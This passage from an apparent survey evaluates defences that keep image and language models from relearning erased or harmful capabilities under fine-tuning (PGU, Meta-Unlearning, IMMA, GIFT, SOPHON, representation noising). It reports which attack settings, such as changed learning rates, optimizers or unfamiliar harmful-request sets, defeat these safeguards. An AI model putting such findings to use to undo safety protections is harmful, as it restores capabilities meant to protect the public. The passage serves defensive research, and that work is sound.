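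The projection does not stop an attacker, although Aladawi and colleagues write that later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure". It applies only to the developer's own 100 steps and is not part of an attacker's optimizer. In the example, an attacker's step with the same error and learning rate moves the response by the full 1, almost three times as far as the hardening step did. If PGU resists fine-tuning, it is probably because it continues the erasure in directions that later training on other subjects rarely affects.

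The reasoning is even weaker for erasure methods that have no training loss to continue. For these methods, the hardening step trains on the retained prompts and then removes the directions those same prompts occupy, which eliminates much of the gradient.

PGU helped in some cases. For Van Gogh's style erased with ESD-u, hardening lowered the peak recognition rate during harmless fine-tuning from 71.4% to 28.6%. Aladawi and colleagues count this as complete protection, although it is only 1.4 points below their threshold. Hardening delayed the return of golf balls from the first stage of fine-tuning to the fourth, but only to the second when the retained concepts were tennis balls and other sports balls, so visual resemblance seems to matter more than category. For golf balls erased with ESD-x, hardening made no difference at any setting.

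They also compared PGU with Meta-Unlearning, a 2025 method by Gao and colleagues. Like IMMA, it simulates attacks, but it is meant to tie the erased concept to related harmless ones, so that fine-tuning to recover the erased concept destroys the harmless ones.

| | ESD-u alone | With PGU | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, highest recognition rate | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf ball, highest recognition rate | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
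| Extra training time | – | 6 minutes | 2 hours |

Each method does better in one of the two tests. Aladawi and colleagues attribute this to how a network stores styles and objects. They argue that a style is spread over many layers, so there are more ways to relearn it than a rehearsal can cover. The tests cover only one style and one object, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. The results also concern concepts that return by accident, not the deliberate attacks that GIFT and IMMA defend against.

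### Judged by the four conditions

None of these methods strongly resists re-adaptation. Representation noising and SOPHON make an attack require several times more resources, which we know because Rosati et al. and Deng et al. looked for attacks that succeed. GIFT and IMMA look at least as strong in their own papers, but their main experiments vary the attack method and not the learning rate or optimizer, the two settings that broke the other methods. I would not take the lack of a known successful attack on GIFT as evidence that it is strong.

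*Stability* varies more across methods. SOPHON's classifier kept 96.2% accuracy on its original task, down from 99.6%. Representation noising lowered scores on common language benchmarks by at most two points, but the share of full answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about what a bomb is, fell from 88% to 71%. IMMA clearly failed, with its average on other objects dropping from 70.6% to 49.3%, and from 63.8% to 25.5% for the model that had to forget garbage trucks. GIFT's safe pictures scored close to those of the undefended model. PGU protects retained concepts only as far as its chosen directions cover them, so 70% coverage does not guarantee that outputs stay exactly the same.

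All the image methods generalize to some degree to new pictures of a concept covered by the defence. Representation noising also resisted unseen kinds of harm from the same dataset, scoring at most 0.14. But when Rosati and colleagues attacked it with 100 questions from a different collection of harmful requests, it scored 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with familiar questions. Adding 230 examples from the new collection to the defence lowered the score to 0.01. A model immunized against harmful answers and then attacked with toxic text did worse than a model with no defence, scoring 0.63 against 0.40 for the weakest attack. A model immunized against one set of explicit photographs may be just as exposed to drawings, and GIFT's tests don't cover this.

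GIFT's strongest advantage is *trainability*, the model's ability to learn harmless material after immunization. DreamBooth could still teach the model a bass guitar after GIFT immunized it against a tortoise plushie, but worked poorly for the same task after IMMA. The noised language model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original, although training on one of them, on news texts, made it easier to attack, raising its score from 0.08 to 0.27. SOPHON is not designed to preserve trainability. Meta-Unlearning is designed to give up some of it, and Aladawi and colleagues point out that its self-destruction affects users with harmless projects as well as attackers.
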